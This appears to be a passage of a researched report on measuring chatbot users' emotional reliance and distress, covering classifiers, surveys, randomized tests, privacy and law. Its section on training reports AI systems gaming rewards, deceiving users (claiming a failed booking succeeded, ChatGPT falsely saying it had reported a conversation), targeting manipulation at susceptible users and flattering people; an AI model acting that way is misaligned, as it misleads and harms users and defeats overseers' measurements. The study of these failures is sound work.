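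The same announcement reports that an update reduced undesired responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure measures the chatbot's responses, so the share of users who rely on it emotionally could stay the same or rise.

Comparing OpenAI's rates with Anthropic's is even harder, because the companies used different definitions, classifiers and units. Opus rated about 0.28% of Claude conversations moderate or severe for attachment, while OpenAI's figure for emotional reliance was 0.15% of weekly users. The first figure is almost twice the second, but this does not show that Claude's users are more attached to their chatbot.

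### How much the definition matters

The definition of mental health use can change the measured rate more than any plausible difference between companies. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a study in which McBain and colleagues used a language model to score 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The rate was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable person sought help with a psychological problem. When they counted any conversation with mental health content, using the same conversations and classifier, the rate was 4.90%, or 23 times as high.

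The broader figure also shows why a test sample's error rates may not apply elsewhere. On 370 conversations that people had coded, the classifier had a recall of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations even if none involved mental health, but it flagged only 4.90% of the full collection. If these error rates apply to the broader definition, correcting for them would give a rate slightly below zero, yet some of the conversations were clearly about mental health. Most likely, the coded sample contained more borderline conversations than the full collection, so the classifier's specificity on the full collection was higher than 95%.

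The 67% precision has the same problem. Together with the other two figures, it implies that about 10% of the coded conversations were real cases. Precision would be lower in a collection with fewer real cases and higher in one with fewer borderline conversations.

McBain and colleagues propose reporting crises, requests for help with a clinical problem, and everyday emotional conversation as separate categories. This would prevent a rise in everyday venting from looking like a rise in crises. A company monitoring over-reliance could similarly separate affection for a chatbot from handing it important decisions and from failed attempts to use it less.

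### What a reliable series needs

To produce a series that a regulator could follow, a company would first have to choose a written definition, a unit and a time period, and keep them constant. If it improves the definition later, it can report the rate under both versions for several months, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the new wording. It should do the same when it changes the classifier. Rescoring old conversations shows how the classifier has changed, but not how users' writing or the chatbot's replies have changed.

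People would therefore also have to check new conversations regularly. Checking a random sample of flagged conversations is far more efficient than trying to measure specificity. In the example with 95% specificity, the classifier flags 5.13% of conversations, and 2.6% of these are real cases. If people checked 2,000 of them, they would find about 53 real cases. This gives an estimate for all conversations of

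5.13% × 53/2,000 = 0.136%

Dividing by the recall of 90% gives an estimated rate of 0.15%, with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. Reaching the same accuracy by measuring specificity would take well over a million labeled conversations.

This method requires someone to read private conversations, which Anthropic and OpenAI both avoided in their large studies. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission in advance, but this has the same selection problem as donated chats. Two people should read each conversation independently, because a single reader's standards may change over months.

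Checking flagged conversations also doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. If the classifier's recall were 45% instead of the assumed 90%, the true rate would be twice the estimate. Reading random unflagged conversations would hardly help, because in this example only about one in 6,300 would be a missed case. A company could instead read conversations that scored just below the threshold, or that a different detector had flagged.

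Some dependent users never write anything a classifier could recognize, so the company would also need to survey users regularly about dependence and link their answers to the classifier's results. A random sample would contain few flagged users, so the company should invite a larger share of them than of other users, then weight the answers to match the whole user base.

Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of users in a month. In the questionnaire, 40% of flagged users and 2% of the others report serious dependence. The estimated share of all users is then

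0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.2%

Flagged users are 20 times as likely as others to be dependent, so the classifier clearly detects something relevant, but it finds only about 9% of dependent users. If dependence increased among the 91% it misses, the flagged rate could stay flat, and only the questionnaire would show the change.

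## Using the scores to judge or train AI models

Besides publishing a rate, a company that scores its users' messages can use the scores to study its users as a group, compare versions of its chatbot, step in when one person seems to be in trouble, or train the chatbot so that users' messages score better. Each use needs different evidence. In the table, the score measures distress.

| Use | What the company wants to know | What the evidence has to show |
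|---|---|---|
| Research on populations | Are users more distressed this month than last? | Averages agree with surveys, and errors stay the same over time |
| Comparing model versions | Does the new version make users more distressed? | Users were assigned at random, and errors are the same for both versions |
| Intervening with one user | Does this person need help now? | Precision and recall are high for individuals, and the intervention helps |
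| Training a model | Which replies should the chatbot give more often? | The score still reflects how users feel after training has changed the chatbot to improve it |

Whether a score is good enough depends on its use. The daily averages from the Austrian news forum followed the community's mood closely, but nobody could have used them to find an individual reader in crisis.

An alarm about an individual user needs to be more precise when flagging someone by mistake could do more harm. An unneeded suggestion to take a break does little harm, while an unneeded police visit could be frightening. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

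A correct alarm can also lead to a bad response. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) notes that chatbots commonly refuse to continue when a user brings up suicide. In psychotherapy, premature or imposed endings are associated with worse outcomes. A company should therefore test its interventions as well as its alarms, though this evidence doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm.

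### Comparing versions by random assignment

Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether vulnerability ratings in Claude's feedback data rose because of new models, new users or greater openness among users. A company can isolate the model's effect with a randomized comparison, giving a new version to a random half of its users while the rest keep the old one. Exams, news and changes in who signs up then affect both halves alike, so a clear difference must come from the version.

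The company has to count everyone it assigned, including people who stop using the chatbot. If the new version drives away people who use it for work, the remaining users will look more dependent even if nobody has changed. The company also needs to give users in both halves a questionnaire, because the new version may change how users write without changing how they feel.

Detecting changes in rare outcomes requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flagged users from 0.15% to 0.18%, a company would need about 290,000 people in each half of the test. If 2% of users report serious dependence in a questionnaire, detecting a rise to 2.4% would take about 21,000 answers from each half. A large chatbot company could manage both, though dependence may take longer to develop than a typical product test lasts.

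Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a randomized test of this kind on Meta's chatbot. They compared three versions, two of which they had trained to earn more "Love" reactions, which are hearts users can attach to a reply. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderately trained version received 9.7% more hearts than the version without this training, and the strongly trained one received 28% more. Random assignment makes it clear that the training caused the increase. But the test counted hearts, so it can't show whether users were better off.

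### Why training on the score is the riskiest use

In reinforcement learning, a chatbot produces many replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. Suppose a company rewards replies when the user's next message contains few distress words, and a user writes that they haven't slept since a breakup.

| The chatbot's reply | How the user feels afterwards | Distress words in the next message |
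|---|---|---|
| Asks what keeps them awake | A little better after describing it | 8% |
| Suggests planning tomorrow's dinner | No better | 0% |
| Assures them that the breakup was all their ex-partner's fault | Better for one evening | 2% |

Training a chatbot to lower users' distress scores would favor replies that change the subject, for example to planning dinner. Measured distress would fall across the platform while users felt as bad as before. The same score might work for research as long as the chatbot changed the subject equally often each month. Training would make it do so more often, because training favors the replies for which the score is most wrong.

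Han and colleagues' work suggests that a score can predict user behavior well but become misleading when a chatbot is trained on it. They built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, which happens to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained on these predictions, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts. But when they trained a chatbot too strongly on the score, it began to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so a farewell can earn one without improving the answer.

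Accuracy on test data doesn't rule out this problem, called reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (2025) compared two models for scoring empathetic replies. Training with the one that did slightly better on a set of human preferences led to severe reward hacking, while training with the other stayed stable.

### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognize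 them from descriptions of their character and still gave the others appropriate advice.

In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

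If a chatbot harms only 2% of users, the average score over all users will barely change, and it may even improve if those users sound pleased. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the problem either, because the therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as the original model.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and many of the descriptions made it nearly explicit that a user was gullible, but the targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

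### When the emotion score is right

Later work used an emotion score as the reward. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays the user and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way and varied the share of simulated users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the trained chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

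Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, and training without any validation-seekers hardly changed it. The chatbots could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but they sided with both more often. Asking the chatbot to tell posters if they were wrong barely helped. Among posters at fault, the share it sided with rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 points with no request.

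This could have happened even if the emotion score was accurate, because many people do feel better when someone tells them they are right. Even a perfect measure of users' feelings would be a poor training target, because a pleasant reply can leave people with a false picture of their own conduct. Approval ratings have the same weakness. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially disempowering than to other conversations.

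Whether the harm spreads to all users depends partly on what information the chatbot has about them. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot sided with nearly all users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and sided less often with other users who were at fault. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A chatbot with a long memory of each user might learn to target users in the same way.

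Common tests of sycophancy and empathy did not reveal the change in the main model that Zhang and colleagues trained. They also examined six empathetic chatbots released by other researchers. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six chatbots sided with them more often than the models they were built from did, although other differences in training could explain part of this.

Training a model to have a pleasant manner can also increase task over-reliance, because users may have more wrong answers to accept. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and about 11 points when users stated a belief of their own.

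Results from two small models and simulated users can't show how large these effects would be in a commercial chatbot. Companies also combine several training goals. Han and colleagues rewarded helpfulness and safety along with hearts, and their moderate version lost little helpfulness. Still, a company that wants to know whether its users are well should keep at least one measure, such as a questionnaire, out of training and avoid using it to choose among many candidate versions. If the company tests 20 versions and always releases the one with the lowest measured distress, it will tend to pick versions for which the measure understates users' distress, even if it never trains on that measure.

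### Testing the chatbot's replies

A company can also judge the chatbot's replies without measuring the user's state of mind. It can give every version the same test conversations, and it has the full text of the replies. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of whether its models' replies encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A language model grades the replies against OpenAI's policies. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the share of compliant replies rose from 50% to 97% between two versions of GPT-5.

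A newer test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), uses a simulated user who reacts to the chatbot and tries to draw it into bad replies. On emotional reliance, 1.1% of replies from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant violated the policies, compared with 3.9% from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this test. It saw no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users, and says it will investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

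The disagreement may arise because a model can get worse in rare, difficult conversations without a visible effect on the average. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that measurements on live traffic can capture how common a risk is and how users' behavior changes, while its tests focus on conversations close to the worst case. Because of this focus, a test score is not a rate of over-reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among teenagers, but warns against reading such results as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in typical use.

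Tests of replies have a practical advantage because they identify something the company can change. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this and some other problems by updating the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. A rise in users' distress scores would not have shown which replies to fix.

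### A million words with one user

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) examines what can happen when nobody acts on such signs. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. When he demanded that it report the conversation to OpenAI, it claimed to have done so, although it couldn't. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

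Adler took safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and ran them on part of the conversation. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for praising the user's uniqueness. A distress score might have missed the problem for weeks, because a man who believes he is saving the world may not sound unhappy.

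These percentages come from one sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, and Adler already knew that the conversation had gone badly. To use the classifiers as an alarm, a company would have to know how often they flag harmless conversations, where a friendly chatbot may also frequently agree with and praise the user.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled 391,562 messages from users and chatbots. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users'. The model's labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' (a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the researchers). The study had no comparison group of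 unharmed users, so it can't show which signs distinguish dangerous conversations from ordinary ones.

### Harm that no single reply reveals

Tests of individual replies can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a user asks every night whether their partner still loves them, and the chatbot gives a kind and sensible answer each time. A grader who saw one of these conversations would approve of it. After two months, the user may be sleeping badly and no longer asking the partner. Morrin argues that much of the risk lies in this kind of gradual change and that companies should evaluate whole dialogues, including when warning signs first appear and whether the chatbot keeps up its safety responses.

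Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If 96.1% of replies comply with a policy and errors are independent, a conversation with 40 replies has an 80% chance of containing at least one violation. At 98.9% compliance, the chance is 36%. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain a violation, but some would contain many.

Signals about the user can reveal patterns that a test of the model's replies misses, such as nightly use, declining contact with friends or growing certainty about a strange belief. OpenAI already combines some safety signals from different conversations through a safeguard called "safety context". Its card for GPT-6 Astra describes the safeguard and reports tests of it on self-harm and violence.

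Morrin recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behavior. The article does not conclude that companies should infer mental states from text, because two people can write similar things in very different states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. It argues from reported cases and related research, so it can't show how common harm that develops slowly is, but it makes a good case for combining tests of a model's replies with questions to users.

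### Privacy and consent

A company has to label individual conversations to calculate a rate, even if the published rate contains no names. Someone could steal those labels, demand them in a lawsuit or use them to target advertising. Published rates for small groups can also expose people. If an employer learns that one of 12 people in a department showed signs of depression, colleagues may guess who it was.

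Consent is easier to obtain for research than for routine monitoring. Moore and colleagues used logs that people had volunteered, and a support organization removed identifiers from some of them before passing them on. But chat logs often describe relatives and friends who never agreed to take part. Morrin proposes linking donated transcripts to health records, which would provide a much better criterion than text alone. The linked data would be extremely sensitive, so Morrin calls for consent, separate storage of identifiers and strict limits on access.

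### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their physical or behavioral characteristics. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, this includes inferring emotion from how someone types but not from what they write. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore may not infer stress from employees' typing rhythm, but this ban does not cover inferring it from the wording of their prompts. The distinction has little to do with how much the data reveal, since keystroke timing has been a weak guide to stress in experiments, while a message may state outright that its writer is suicidal.

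The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a person's mental health as health data, which companies may process only under special conditions, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. A label such as "possible depression" on a user's account is therefore probably health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. It is less clear whether a score that only indicates hesitant wording counts. The GDPR applies to the scoring even if the only output is truly anonymous statistics, which the regulation does not cover.

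California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect at the start of 2026. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, sets safeguards against harmful content and calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Chatbots must remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will not measure over-reliance, and a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis or that the company has become better at noticing them.

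### Users who know they are being scored

People may write differently once they know that software is scanning their text for signs of distress. A ChatGPT reply to Brooks stated that phrases such as "I'm in distress" automatically triggered a critical alert. ChatGPT had no way to check this, but users who believe it may use such phrases to get a human's attention, or avoid them for fear of losing access. Others may present their own troubles as a scene from a novel.

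A trend can look better than it is if users start hiding how they feel. Suppose 1% of users are seriously distressed and a classifier detects 80% of them, so it correctly flags 0.8% of all users. After the company announces the monitoring, some users hide their distress, and the classifier detects only 60%. The flagged share falls to 0.6%, which looks like a 25% improvement even though 1% of users are still seriously distressed.

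The GDPR generally requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, so keeping the monitoring secret is not a good solution. A company could instead inform a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest, then compare text scores and mood ratings between the two groups, as it would when testing a new chatbot tone.
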